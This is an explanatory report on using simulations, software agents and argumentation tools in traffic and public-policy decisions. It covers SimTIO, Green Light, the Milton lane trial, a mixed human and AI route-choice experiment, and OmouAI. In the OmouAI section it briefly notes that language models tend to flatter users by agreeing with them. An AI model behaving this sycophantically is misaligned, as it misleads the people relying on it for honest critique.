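A council can count the cars on Station Road today, but it needs a forecast to estimate how many cars a barrier on Mill Lane would send there next year. Such forecasts often come from traffic simulations. The expert agents at the school junction relied on an imagined simulation. Researchers are now building systems that use real simulators to test road changes and to find ones worth testing.

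In an early step, *TrafficGPT* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to programs that analyse traffic data and run simulations, so that a traffic manager could operate them in ordinary language. *SimTIO* (Li and Ke, 2026) also uses language models to help choose road changes.

### How SimTIO searches for a plan

SimTIO runs on SUMO, a simulator that moves every vehicle through a street network second by second. The search has six steps and allows at most seven simulations of possible changes.

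1. Diagnose: SUMO simulates the traffic on the existing roads. A formula scores each stretch of road for congestion, mainly by speed and density, and the ten worst become the target. This list then stays fixed, so a plan can't look good by moving a queue to a stretch that isn't on it.
2. Propose: the program picks one action at random from each of three families. The first retimes a traffic light. The second changes a road, by lowering its speed limit, closing it or making it one-way. The third diverts some drivers around a congested stretch.
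3. Simulate: SUMO runs each action separately.
4. Revise: each family has its own language-model agent. Up to two of the actions go back to their agents, along with the measured results and any constraints that the action broke. The agent chooses a revision from a catalogue in which every entry alters one detail, such as diverting half the drivers instead of a quarter.
5. Combine: SUMO tests up to two pairs of compatible actions. It simulates each pair together, because two changes that work well alone can interfere with each other.
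6. Choose: the program picks the plan that most reduces the time lost on the ten target stretches, provided that it meets every constraint. If no plan does, the program recommends doing nothing.

The constraints are strict:

- Time lost on the target stretches must fall by at least 1%.
- Average delay across the network may rise by at most 1%, and time lost on adjoining roads by at most 5%.
- At least as many trips must finish, and SUMO must not have to move more vehicles that are stuck.
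- Every trip must keep its starting point and destination.

These are the kind of hard limits that Nora's model lacked.

Li and Ke call an entry in the catalogue "legal" if the simulator can carry it out. Nobody has checked whether a council has the power, money or staff to do the same on a real street. The agents can't add actions to the catalogue, so they will never propose a crossing guard or a new bus stop.

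The agents don't argue with each other either. Each must give a reason for its choice and name a risk, but the final selection uses only the simulation results. A group of people could use these reasons and risks, for instance to ask about a side road where drivers might wait too long after the change.

### What the tests found

Li and Ke tested SimTIO on street networks from Albany, Troy, Ann Arbor, Los Angeles and Manhattan. They generated three random sets of 2,400 trips for each network, which gave 15 cases. They compared the language-model agents with a random search and with a fixed rule that targeted the worst bottleneck and the nearest traffic light. All three methods had the same constraints and the same limit on simulations.

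| | Language-model agents | Random search | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an acceptable improvement, out of 15 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Average cut in time lost on the target stretches | 9.18% | 9.00% | 9.60% |
| Average cut in delay across the network | 2.78% | 3.03% | 2.69% |

The agents found an acceptable plan slightly more often, but the fixed rule achieved a larger cut on the target stretches in nine of the 15 cases. The differences in the size of the cut could easily be due to chance (p = 0.407 against random search and 0.639 against the fixed rule). These results give little reason to think the language models chose better than a simple rule. Most of the performance came from the simulator and the constraints, which all three methods shared.

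Most of the overall benefit came from Manhattan, where average delay fell by 10.7%, or about 26 seconds a trip. Delay fell by an average of 0.8% in the other four networks, and the gain in Albany was about a fifth of a second.

SimTIO measures delay, completed trips, carbon dioxide and average speed. It doesn't measure accidents, noise, cost, access to facilities or how long pedestrians wait, and it doesn't show which groups of people gain or lose. Four of the 13 plans that the language-model version recommended were lower speed limits. These might also prevent injuries, but SimTIO doesn't count that benefit when it evaluates the plans.

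Carbon dioxide and average speed don't affect the choice of plan. Li and Ke checked afterwards whether another tested plan was better than the chosen one on carbon dioxide, average speed or either kind of delay, and no worse on the others. They found such a plan in four of the 15 cases. The check would miss a plan with slightly more delay on the target stretches but far less carbon dioxide, a trade-off a council might want to discuss.

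### Simulated travellers who weigh arguments

In SimTIO's simulations, each traveller makes the same trip by car whatever happens to the road. In *ADP* (2023), Leturc and Balbo instead simulated 5,000 travellers who choose between car, bus, bicycle and walking. They wanted to predict the effect of a low-emission zone, which only low-emission vehicles may enter. They argue that planners who consider only traffic flow when drawing such a zone neglect what travellers need, and that most drivers will then go around it.

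The model contains 22 possible arguments, and each traveller's circumstances determine which ones apply. An argument can support some ways of travelling, oppose others and attack other arguments. The program finds the grounded extension, the cautious set of accepted arguments described earlier. The score for each way of travelling is the number of accepted arguments for it, divided by the total number of accepted arguments for and against it. If no accepted argument supports or opposes it, the score is zero.

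Leturc and Balbo print the graph for one traveller, to whom 13 arguments apply. These five attack others:

| Argument | Supports | Opposes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ready to change how they travel | None | None | All the others except travel time |
| Travel time | Car | Bus, bicycle, walking | Distance, cost, pollution and four more |
| Distance | Car, bus | Bicycle, walking | Cost, pollution and five more |
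| Cost | Bicycle, walking | Car, bus | Travel time, distance and four more |
| Pollution | Bicycle, walking | Car, bus | Travel time, distance and four more |

The other eight, which include bad weather and the health benefits of cycling, attack nothing.

Nothing attacks "not ready to change", so it is accepted first. It defeats cost and pollution, the only arguments that attack travel time, so travel time is accepted too. Every other argument is defeated. The car scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so this traveller drives around the zone.

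This result depends on the argument "not ready to change". If we delete only that argument, every remaining argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and all four ways of travelling score 0. Leturc and Balbo break ties for this traveller in an order they set arbitrarily (bus, bicycle, walking, car), so the same person would then take the bus.

They then ran six scenarios, in which travellers either took the fastest route or weighed arguments.

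| How travellers choose | Zone | Car | Bicycle | Walking | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | No | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Arguments | No | 49.4% | 30.4% | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| Fastest | Yes | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Arguments | Yes | 44.1% | 29.7% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| Arguments, with the distance threshold cut from 200 to 0 | Yes | 48.0% | 26.8% | 16.3% | 8.9% |
| As above, with less tolerance of pollution | Yes | 44.5% | 23.5% | 17.4% | 14.6% |

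The zone reduces the share of travellers who drive by about five percentage points under either method. But fewer people drive to begin with when they weigh arguments, so the zone causes about 11% of drivers to switch, compared with 5% when everyone takes the fastest route.

Leturc and Balbo set the thresholds arbitrarily, such as counting a trip as too slow if it takes more than 1.2 times as long as the fastest one, so these numbers are not a forecast for any real city. They also assumed that everyone owns a car, that 40% are ready to change how they travel and that one traveller in ten has a medical emergency. Changing the distance threshold alone raised the share of drivers by almost four points, which nearly cancels the effect of the zone. They say the argument model is closer to reality than the fastest-route model, but they had no data on real travellers to check this, and they describe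 the work as preliminary.

The model is more useful for showing people which assumptions to dispute. A resident can see why a simulated traveller still drives and object that a cheap bus pass would make many people more willing to switch. The resident could not see the assumption behind the traveller's choice if the simulation showed only the total number of cars.

### Engineers review suggestions for traffic lights

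Some cities use software that suggests changes to traffic lights, and engineers decide whether to make them. Google's Green Light infers a junction's signal timings from anonymized data on how phones move through it, then looks for small adjustments that would reduce stops and delays. It was running in 18 cities by May 2025. In July 2026, Vancouver began a pilot that will last until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

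Google Research's *Green Light* describes a dashboard that shows each suggestion with supporting data and lets engineers accept or reject it. A typical suggestion in Boston is to take five seconds from one phase of the lights and add them to another. The software has no connection to the signal controls, so engineers have to make the change themselves. The City of Boston said in 2024 that its engineers assess every suggestion for safety, feasibility and effectiveness. A few weeks later, Green Light reports the change's effects and recommends keeping or reversing it.

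Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, says in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that this review can catch mistakes, because the software sometimes misinterprets the sequence of lights at a complicated junction. The software also does not account for some of the people who use the street. Near a train station, for example, a longer signal cycle might help drivers but would keep pedestrians, the street's main users, waiting.

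Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored Green Light's suggestions for a similar reason. The suggested timings would probably have meant fewer stops for cars, but the engineers had deliberately timed some lights to favour buses or to keep through traffic out of residential areas.

Some evidence of benefit comes from outside Google. Boston evaluated its changes with the traffic data company INRIX. By May 2025 the city had retimed 114 junctions, and average delay at the newly retimed ones had fallen by 13.5% and unnecessary stops by 20%, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. Franklin-Hodge later put the reduction in delay at 13%, after the city had used suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 junctions with signals.

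However, the city's announcement mentions no comparison with similar junctions that kept their old timings. Green Light targets congested places, where delay might have fallen anyway. Some of the gains came from discovering broken vehicle detectors or badly configured signals. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan who is developing a similar tool, told Scientific American that results depend on the baseline. His tool reduced stops by up to 30% in one Michigan town, but he gives this little weight because the town's lights relied on old traffic counts.

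Franklin-Hodge also reports that Boston reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because they didn't help or did harm. Engineers had reviewed and accepted all of these suggestions. This is a good reason for a city to measure the effect of each change, even one an expert has approved, and to be ready to undo it.

### How to challenge a simulation

In Milton, a town just south of Boston, we can compare a disputed simulation with what happened next, which is rarely possible. Randolph Avenue had four lanes and about 70 crashes a year. A 2021 study rejected reducing it to three lanes because traffic models predicted long queues. In *Milton*, a consultants' memo for the state transport department (MassDOT), Stathopoulos and Lizza (2024) simulated three ways of removing a lane and concluded that none was feasible. They expected heavy congestion in at least one rush hour and drivers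 diverting to local roads.

MassDOT tried it anyway in October 2025. The Town of Milton's *Route 28 Pilot Road Diet Select Board Meeting Presentation* (2025) describes the trial as a way to check the models against reality, using road markings, signs and movable kerbs. MilNeil (2026), in *MassDOT Removed A Lane From A State Highway in Milton*, reports that traffic fell by 13% to 17% on the avenue and also fell on nearby roads, and that crashes fell by 60%. The state's crash figures suggest a smaller drop, to roughly half the earlier level, with 31 crashes in 2026 up to 25 November, or about 34 a year.

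MilNeil concludes that the models were wrong. The fall in traffic on nearby roads is evidence against the forecast that drivers would divert there, but the forecast of slower journeys may have been right. MassDOT's *About the Milton Route 28 Road Diet Pilot* says the department anticipated the effects on travel times and considers them acceptable for the sake of safety. MassDOT has kept the new layout.

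Someone who doubts a simulation can start with its demand, the trips it assumes people will make. The consultants in Milton simulated the traffic they expected in 2033, after ten years of growth, but traffic fell once the lane was gone. A resident could have asked them to run the model again with 15% fewer cars. SimTIO's demand is easier to challenge, because its random trips don't match any real counts and Manhattan gets no more of them than Troy. The random draw also affects which method looks best. The language-model agents achieved the largest average cut on the target stretches with two of the three sets of trips, and the fixed rule did with the third. Li and Ke say that practical use would require demand calibrated to local conditions.

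Whether the simulated drivers can react also matters. In SimTIO, drivers keep their original routes unless the plan diverts them, so nobody avoids a road after its speed limit drops. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) uses SUMO to test signal timings in downtown Denver with drivers who can change route every 60 seconds, which is more realistic. Real people can also travel at another time, take a bus or stay at home.

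Leaving out these reactions tends to bias a simulation in favour of road capacity. It will exaggerate the queues if every simulated driver still turns up after a lane closes, and the time saved if a faster junction attracts no new simulated drivers, as in the school dialogue. Someone who wants to narrow a road and someone who opposes widening one can therefore both object that the simulation leaves out drivers' reactions.

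A simulation can also miss harm outside the area it covers. The study area in Milton ran along the avenue, although the consultants expected drivers to move to local roads. Green Light can coordinate neighbouring lights, but it doesn't analyse whole networks. Franklin-Hodge warns that helping one junction might push queues to another with less room for them. SimTIO checks delay across the network and on adjoining roads, but it adds the delays on adjoining roads together, so one residential street could get much worse while the total stays within the 5% limit. A resident of that street should ask for its figures separately.

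It is also worth checking that the simulation covers the proposal under discussion. All three designs in the consultants' memo kept two lanes in one direction. MassDOT's layout has one travel lane each way, with space in the middle for turning, so the trial removed more capacity than any design the consultants simulated.

Finally, people can accept every number and still reject the conclusion. The consultants measured travel time, delay, speed and queues, but not crashes. They called the change infeasible because it would cause congestion. This practical argument assumes that avoiding congestion matters more than any safety benefit the change would bring. MassDOT ranked safety above avoiding congestion. If the consultants had reported only the expected delays, the town could have openly debated which mattered more.

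Under either Prakken's rule or Nora's, a dispute about the forecast would have blocked the change. In Milton, the models helped delay it for years. The trial produced better evidence than another round of simulation could have, and MassDOT could have repainted the old lanes if it had failed. A pedestrian bridge is much harder to undo, so a council has to question the forecast more thoroughly before building one.

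## Three experiments with people and software agents in one group

Boston's engineers can reject anything Green Light suggests. In other systems, software agents act alongside people. One agent makes the final decision in a game about a national park, some assist operators at busy intersections, and others choose between the same two roads as human drivers. None of these systems lets a person change an agent's choice by giving it a reason.

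### A software manager for a national park

*Design of a Participatory Decision Making Agent Architecture Based on Argumentation* (Sordoni, Briot and colleagues, 2010) describes SimParc, a game in which players argue about how strictly to protect each area of an imaginary park. As in Brazil, a council of stakeholders advises the park manager, who decides. The players represent groups such as local residents, tourism operators and environmentalists. For each area, they choose among nine levels of protection defined by Brazilian law, of which "Intangible" is the strictest.

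Each player starts with a role and an objective, and proposes a level for every area. The players see each other's proposals, negotiate and commit to final ones. The manager then decides. Afterwards, players can check how close the result is to their objective, ask for an explanation and say how far they accept the decision.

A person or a program can play the manager. A program is useful when no expert is available, and it lets researchers repeat a session with the same manager or change one of the manager's features. For example, a "preservationist" manager puts ecosystems first, while a "socio-conservationist" accepts some harvesting if it does no lasting damage.

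The program first forms its own ranking of the levels that the law allows. Some of its rules turn facts about the park into goals. For example, if there is a danger of fire, the program adopts the goal of avoiding fires, with a strength of 4. Other rules score how well each level serves a goal, such as 0.8 for Intangible and 0.4 for the less strict Primitive. An argumentation system selects the goals to pursue, and the program ranks the levels by how well they serve those goals.

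The program then takes the players' votes into account. With three levels to rank, a player's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2 and the last 1. An "influence function" compares the player's score for a level, x, with the manager's score for it, y:

φ(x, y) = x if x = y, and x / |x − y| otherwise.

The function halves a score that differs from the manager's by two points and leaves it unchanged if the difference is one point or less.

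Finally, the program combines the adjusted scores with a formula called the Choquet integral. For three players and three levels, this adds 5/9 of the lowest score, 3/9 of the middle one and 1/9 of the highest, so even one player's dislike pulls down a level's combined score. The table shows the calculation for an example from Sordoni and colleagues. This report adds the last row, which leaves out the influence function.

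| | Intangible | Primitive | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Manager | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 1 after adjustment | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Final score | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Final score without adjustment | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Primitive wins with or without the adjustment, and the other two levels stay in the same order. The adjustment even lowers the score of Extensive, the manager's favourite. Player 1 gave Extensive only one point, and the function cuts this to half a point because the cut depends on how far apart the two scores are, not on which is higher.

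The function can still change a result. If all three players voted like player 1, each would end up with 1.5, 2 and 0.5 points, and Primitive would win even though every player had put Intangible first and the manager had put Extensive first. Primitive may be a fair compromise, since everyone ranked it second, but the manager would have overruled a unanimous vote. Sordoni and colleagues want to model managers from autocratic to fully democratic by varying a parameter, but the function in their example has no such parameter.

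To justify a decision, the program shows the rules behind its own ranking. In one case, it ranks Intangible above a level called Recuperation. The argument for Intangible is that the area's endangered species and tropical forest call for maximal protection, while the argument for Recuperation is that damage from fire and farming makes restoration necessary. A player can see which facts the program used, but these arguments don't explain the effect of the votes. In the example with three players, the manager's arguments would support Extensive, although the decision was Primitive.

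Sordoni and colleagues explain that the program also isn't directly exposed to the players' discussions, so its knowledge doesn't change during the game. If a tourism operator convinced everyone that the fire danger had passed, the program would still try to avoid fires, and the players could change only their own votes. Sordoni and colleagues left arguing with the manager to future work.

The researchers had not yet tried the software manager with players. In two test sessions in January 2009, people played the nine stakeholders and the manager, and eight of the ten were experts in park management. Questionnaires and recorded discussions suggested that the experts had refined their negotiating strategies and that a complete beginner had learned about environmental management. The researchers tested the software manager separately on sample scenarios, and experts on the team approved the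 results. SimParc therefore shows how software could be given the final say, but not whether players would accept its decisions.

### Assistants at the intersections

Assistant agents have a smaller role, since they decide only whether to help. In *Human-Agent Team Based on Decision Matrices*, Razakatiana, Kolski and colleagues (2024) studied several groups of human operators and software assistants managing traffic at simulated intersections. The groups coordinated through decision matrices, which are payoff tables from game theory, rather than through argument.

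*Matrices Based on Descriptors for Analyzing the Interactions between Agents and Humans* (2023), a related paper from the same two institutions, explains how such a matrix can work. The agent rates how critical the situation is, how heavy the operator's workload is and how experienced the operator is, each from 1 to 5. High criticality, a heavy workload and low experience are reasons to help. The designer chooses a threshold for helping.

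Suppose the threshold is 3 and the agent considers only criticality, which is 4. Each cell shows the agent's payoff first and the operator's second.

| | Operator cooperates | Operator works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Agent stays out | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

The agent looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Here the agent does better by helping, whatever the operator does, and the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate.

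If criticality falls to 2, every 4 in the table becomes a 2, and there are two equilibria. In one, the agent helps an operator who is working alone. In the other, the operator asks for help and the agent stays out. The matrix gives no reason to prefer either, so the agent selects one.

The agent combines all three ratings by calculating a matrix for each and taking an average, using weights the designer sets. A higher threshold makes the agent help less often, which gives operators more practice and helps them keep their skills. In calculations that gave criticality and workload equal weight, the agent intervened in 96% of cases with the lowest threshold and 50% with the highest.

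The method depends on accurate ratings. The 2023 model assumes that the agent's estimate of an operator's workload and experience matches the operator's own, but a program might rate a calm operator as idle. The model lets participants tell each other what they plan to do and ask for a different action, but it doesn't let an operator show that a rating is wrong. An agent that rates an operator as very inexperienced will offer help whatever the operator says.

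*Human-agent Interaction based on Game Theory* began the intersection research with one operator and one assistant. *Game Theory-based Human-Assistant Agent Interaction Model* added a second operator and recalculated the matrix in every cycle of the simulation. For the larger groups, Razakatiana and colleagues report that the model was relatively efficient despite its simplicity, because it accounts for the context and which agents may be available. They present this as evidence that the approach is feasible, which is a lower standard than showing that traffic moves better with the assistants than without them.

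A matrix suits a control room, where an operator may have only seconds to act and no time to argue. Operators could instead argue about the threshold and weights before a shift, and change them afterwards if the agents had interfered too much or too little.

### Twenty drivers and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured how people and language-model agents affect each other when they share roads. In September 2026, they ran 24 online rooms with 20 drivers each. Eight rooms had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. The other 240 drivers were people.

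In each of 40 rounds, every driver took one of two identical roads. The computer assigned the roads at random in the first round, and the drivers chose for themselves after that. A trip took 20 minutes plus 4 minutes for each driver on that road. If 10 drivers took each road, everyone needed 60 minutes. If 15 took one road, they needed 80 minutes each and the other 5 needed 40.

The drivers couldn't talk to each other. They saw their own travel times from the last five rounds and a daily traffic advisory. The advisory named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round. It then warned that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road, which might become congested.

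Every agent used GPT-5.4 mini, with a separate request for each decision. The people knew that some drivers were software, but not how many or which ones. Their pay included a bonus of up to £2 for short travel times.

Ezaki and colleagues measured imbalance by taking one road's share of the drivers in each round, finding how far it was from one half, and averaging these distances over rounds 6 to 40:

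imbalance = average of |share − ½|

The imbalance is 0 for an even split, 0.25 for a split of 15 to 5, and 0.5 when everyone takes the same road. If each of the 20 drivers chose by tossing a coin, the expected imbalance would be 0.088.

People in separate rooms without agents did about as well as coin tosses would, with an average imbalance of 0.09 and an average trip of 62 minutes. Agents on their own did much worse. In groups of 50, the warning led about 96% of them to take the same road, and the average trip took 95 minutes. When the advisory named the emptier road but left out the warning, the average trip took 64 minutes.

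With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Few did, and the pattern persisted after 100 rounds. In 89% of a sample of their stated reasons, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Nearly all of them avoided the road they expected to fill up, so it stayed almost empty.

Experience did little to correct this. In groups of 20 agents, an agent had only a 3% chance of switching roads after a slow trip. The few agents that reached the fast road returned to the slow one in the next round.

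The table shows the results when people and agents shared the roads. The second row gives the estimated imbalance if people had behaved as they did in people-only groups, and agents as they did in agent-only groups.

| | 5 agents | 10 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Imbalance expected if nobody adapted | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| How often people took the road named in the advisory | 65% | 83% | 91% |
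| People's average trip (minutes) | 61.3 | 57.2 | 43.5 |
| Agents' average trip (minutes) | 61.2 | 66.5 | 80.2 |
| Room average (minutes) | 61.3 | 61.9 | 71.0 |

Only the people adapted. In rooms with 15 agents, people took the road named in the advisory 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% of the time in the last ten rounds. The agents took it at most 2% of the time on average. With all 15 agents on one road, imbalance can't fall below 0.25 even if all five people take the other, so the people did nearly everything they could to even out the traffic.

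*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) quotes the view that nobody can deduce a mixed group's results from the behaviour of people or machines alone. The gap between the first two rows of the table supports this view.

In rooms with 15 agents, people's trips were about 37 minutes shorter than the agents', a difference that the room average does not show. More than half of the 240 participants averaged under 60 minutes across the mixed rooms, while no agent did. If agents like these chose routes for clients, the clients could be worse off than people who chose for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. A council that lets software stand in for absent residents should therefore compare the absent residents' results with those of residents who take part in person.

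### How far the route-choice results go

Ezaki and colleagues are cautious about attributing the greater imbalance to the larger share of agents. They grouped the 24 rooms into eight sets, each with one room of every type. In all eight sets, the room with 15 agents was less balanced than the room with 5. If the number of agents had no effect and the sets were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. But some sets drew people from the same recruitment sessions. Treating related sets as one unit raises the chance to 1 in 16 or 1 in 4, depending on how broadly they define "related".

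The researchers also filled the rooms that needed more people first, so the number of agents in a room may have been related to when people arrived and how long they waited. Technical faults and recruitment problems delayed six rooms, which the researchers completed after seeing results from the others. They recommend repeating the experiment on different days and assigning people to rooms at random.

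These problems affect the findings about people's behaviour more than the finding of imbalance in rooms with 15 agents. In 80% of the rounds analysed, all 15 agents took the same road, so the imbalance would have been large with any five people. It is less certain whether other people would adapt as well.

Comparisons with the unmixed groups are also imperfect because Ezaki and colleagues ran those groups at other times. Only the agents were instructed to consider how other drivers might react, which may explain part of the difference between people and agents. It can't explain all of it, because the agents got the same instruction when the advisory had no warning, and in that case they split fairly evenly between the roads.

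The result also depends on the model. In groups made up only of Claude Haiku 4.5 or only of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning also made agents avoid the emptier road more often, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to the average trip, respectively, and neither group settled permanently on one road. When GPT-5.4 mini used its reasoning setting, trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning, compared with 91.5 minutes without reasoning.

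However, a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, did badly at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, with an average trip of 92 minutes. Neither a newer model nor more reasoning reliably solves the problem, so anyone planning to use such agents would have to test them as a group.

Sending a message to only some of the agents can shorten the average trip. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when every agent saw the previous round's travel times. It fell to 65 minutes when five agents received the advisory and warning instead, and rose to 95 when all 20 did. A few warned agents offset the others' tendency to crowd onto the faster road. If the council closed Mill Lane and warned every navigation agent that drivers were likely to divert to Station Road, the warning could send them all onto a third street.

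### Many agents, one model

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing this kind of risk in 2021 as algorithmic monoculture. They showed that decision-makers who share one algorithm can do worse as a group than independent ones, because the algorithm's errors affect them all at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that when agents respond to conditions they have created together, as drivers do, these shared errors don't average out as the number of agents grows.

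*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much a group loses in this way. Agents built on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68. Ten such agents contributed as much as roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

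N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. However many agents join, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 1.5 in this case. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents would be worth 2.2 independent forecasters and any larger number at most 2.5. A market of ten honest agents built on one model got 67.6% of the answers right, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent.

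Using several models therefore helps somewhat. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that combined models, so it is unclear whether a mix would have spread the drivers more evenly. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) warns that agents can also adjust how similar their choices are in response to incentives, so a mix of models might behave more uniformly than separate tests of each model suggest.

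*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that apparent excess agreement can almost disappear when an analyst chooses a different definition of independence or a different set of models and questions. For instance, two good forecasters will agree on easy questions without copying each other. The route-choice experiment is less open to this objection because it measures the harm in minutes of travel time.

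Unlike voting, argumentation gives a group some protection against duplicate objections. Suppose eight software agents at the Mill Lane meeting run on the same model, and all object that closure would crowd Station Road. A vote would count them eight times, but in Dung's scheme repeating an objection doesn't make it stronger, and evidence that defeats one copy defeats them all. Methods that give arguments numerical strengths lose this protection if the moderator enters the copies separately. If all eight agents miss an objection, no method helps unless someone else raises it.

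### Not knowing who is software

In the mixed rooms, Ezaki and colleagues ended by asking people what percentage of the drivers had been software. On average, people guessed 63% when the true figure was 25%, 67% when it was 50%, and 69% when it was 75%. In rooms with five agents, the average guess was therefore equivalent to about 13 agents.

The drivers could adapt despite this because they only needed to know which road was faster, and they got that feedback 40 times. A group discussing a road closure gets no such feedback before it decides, so its members have to judge each contribution partly by its source. Hemmatian and colleagues mention clinical teams that develop blind spots in diagnosis when they are wrong about whether a person or a machine is responsible for a judgement.

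Residents at a public meeting could mistake eight copies of a model for eight neighbours, which would make its view look like local opinion. They could also mistake real neighbours for software and may then dismiss objections that deserve an answer. The organizers could label every software contribution with the name of the model and the person it acts for, which would also let the moderator group similar arguments from the same model.

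Ezaki and colleagues didn't test such labels, which could create a problem. Earlier research that they cite found that people readily exploit machines they expect to cooperate. For example, a shopkeeper who knew that a parent's agent always accepted the second offer could make a poor first one.

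## A language-model system for arguing over public policy

Unlike the systems just described, OmouAI lets a person change the result by giving reasons. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) present it in *OMOUAI* as the first system they know of that combines language models with argumentation specifically for deliberation about public policy. A user debates a policy claim with simulated participants. A language model writes and scores their arguments, and a fixed formula then calculates how strong the claim is.

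OmouAI is designed to address two problems with ordinary chatbots. First, language models tend to agree with whoever is using them, a habit called sycophancy, which makes them poor critics of a user's plan. Second, a chatbot's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. OmouAI calculates its verdict from arguments that the user can see, so anyone can trace it.

### Building the graph

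Suppose a council officer wants to examine the claim "The council should close Mill Lane to cars at the start and end of the school day". The debate has five parts.

1. Set up: the officer enters the claim, chooses the simulated participants, called personas, and selects the goals that the debate will measure. These can come from an outside list, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Here they might be "fewer children are hurt on the road" and "local shops keep their trade".
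2. Generate: the model receives one argument, along with everything already attached to it, and writes a single argument for or against it on behalf of a persona. It can also decline, if that persona has nothing to add.
3. Score: the model gives the new argument a base score between 0 and 1.
4. Contribute: the officer writes messages in ordinary language. The model classifies each one as an argument, a request for a persona to argue something, or a question about the state of the debate.
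5. Evaluate: the formula calculates a strength for every argument, including the claim and each goal.

The system uses three kinds of persona. A stakeholder represents an affected group, a domain expert argues only from evidence, and a devil's advocate only attacks. Each persona's description lists three to five values, the kinds of evidence it accepts and how cautiously it reasons. The description contains little else because earlier research found that irrelevant personal details make a model's imitation worse.

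Every argument also has a type, which determines what its base score measures.

| Type | Subject | Example | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | The present situation | Most of last year's accidents on Mill Lane happened at lunchtime | The evidence the persona finds for it |
| Predictive | What the policy would cause | Closing the lane will make the journey to school safer | The evidence the persona finds for it |
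| Normative | What ought to happen | The council should put children's safety before trade | How far the persona's values endorse it |

The first two types are epistemic arguments. Labelling arguments by type helps the officer choose a reply, since accident records can settle the first example but not the third. But the type affects only the base score. The formula then treats all arguments alike, so a firmly held value can cancel out a well-established fact. Atkinson and Bench-Capon prevented this by making every audience rank truth first. A persona's normative arguments are also likely to score well whatever their merits, because the model scores them against the same values it used to write them.

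When the officer makes a point, the model restates it as a single argument and proposes where to attach it and whether it should be an attack or a support. The officer confirms or redirects this link before the argument enters the graph. This check is valuable because a wrong link would push the result the wrong way. The officer also states their confidence on a five-level scale, which sets the argument's base score.

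### Calculating a strength

The graph is written ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where A is the set of arguments, R⁻ the attacks, R⁺ the supports, and τ the function that gives each argument its base score. The claim and the goals belong to A and have a neutral base score of 0.5. Arg&Dec, described earlier, uses the same kind of graph.

OmouAI offers several formulas for the calculation. One is DF-QuAD, which begins with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. These keep their base scores. For any other argument, it first combines the strengths of the attackers, a₁ to aₙ:

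v₋ = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

It combines the supporters into v₊ in the same way. With no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding value is 0. An argument with base score b then gets this strength:

- b + (1 − b)(v₊ − v₋), if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers
- b − b(v₋ − v₊), if the attackers are stronger

The "DF" in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free". Under Arg&Dec's averaging method, a claim that starts at 0.5 and has one attacker with a score of 0.6 ends up at 0.2, but adding a very weak supporter, with a score of 0.01, raises it to about 0.35. Under DF-QuAD, the same supporter raises it only to 0.205.

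On Mill Lane, suppose the parent persona supports closure by predicting a safer journey to school, with a base score of 0.8. The shopkeeper persona attacks closure by predicting a loss of trade, with 0.6. The claim's strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

The officer then objects that most of last year's accidents happened at lunchtime, when the lane would be open. If this attack has a strength of 0.5, the strength of the parent's prediction falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The claim's attacker (0.6) is now stronger than its supporter (0.4), so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

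If the two predictions also bear on the goals, the officer would see these results.

| | Before the objection | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: close the lane | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Goal: fewer children are hurt | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Goal: shops keep their trade | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The goals' scores are more informative than the claim's single score of 0.4 because they show that, even after the objection, the arguments still favour closure on safety and count against it on trade. None of these scores is a probability or measures the size of an effect. A goal with a score of 0.9 is supported by strong arguments, but the effect could be one fewer injury or ten fewer.

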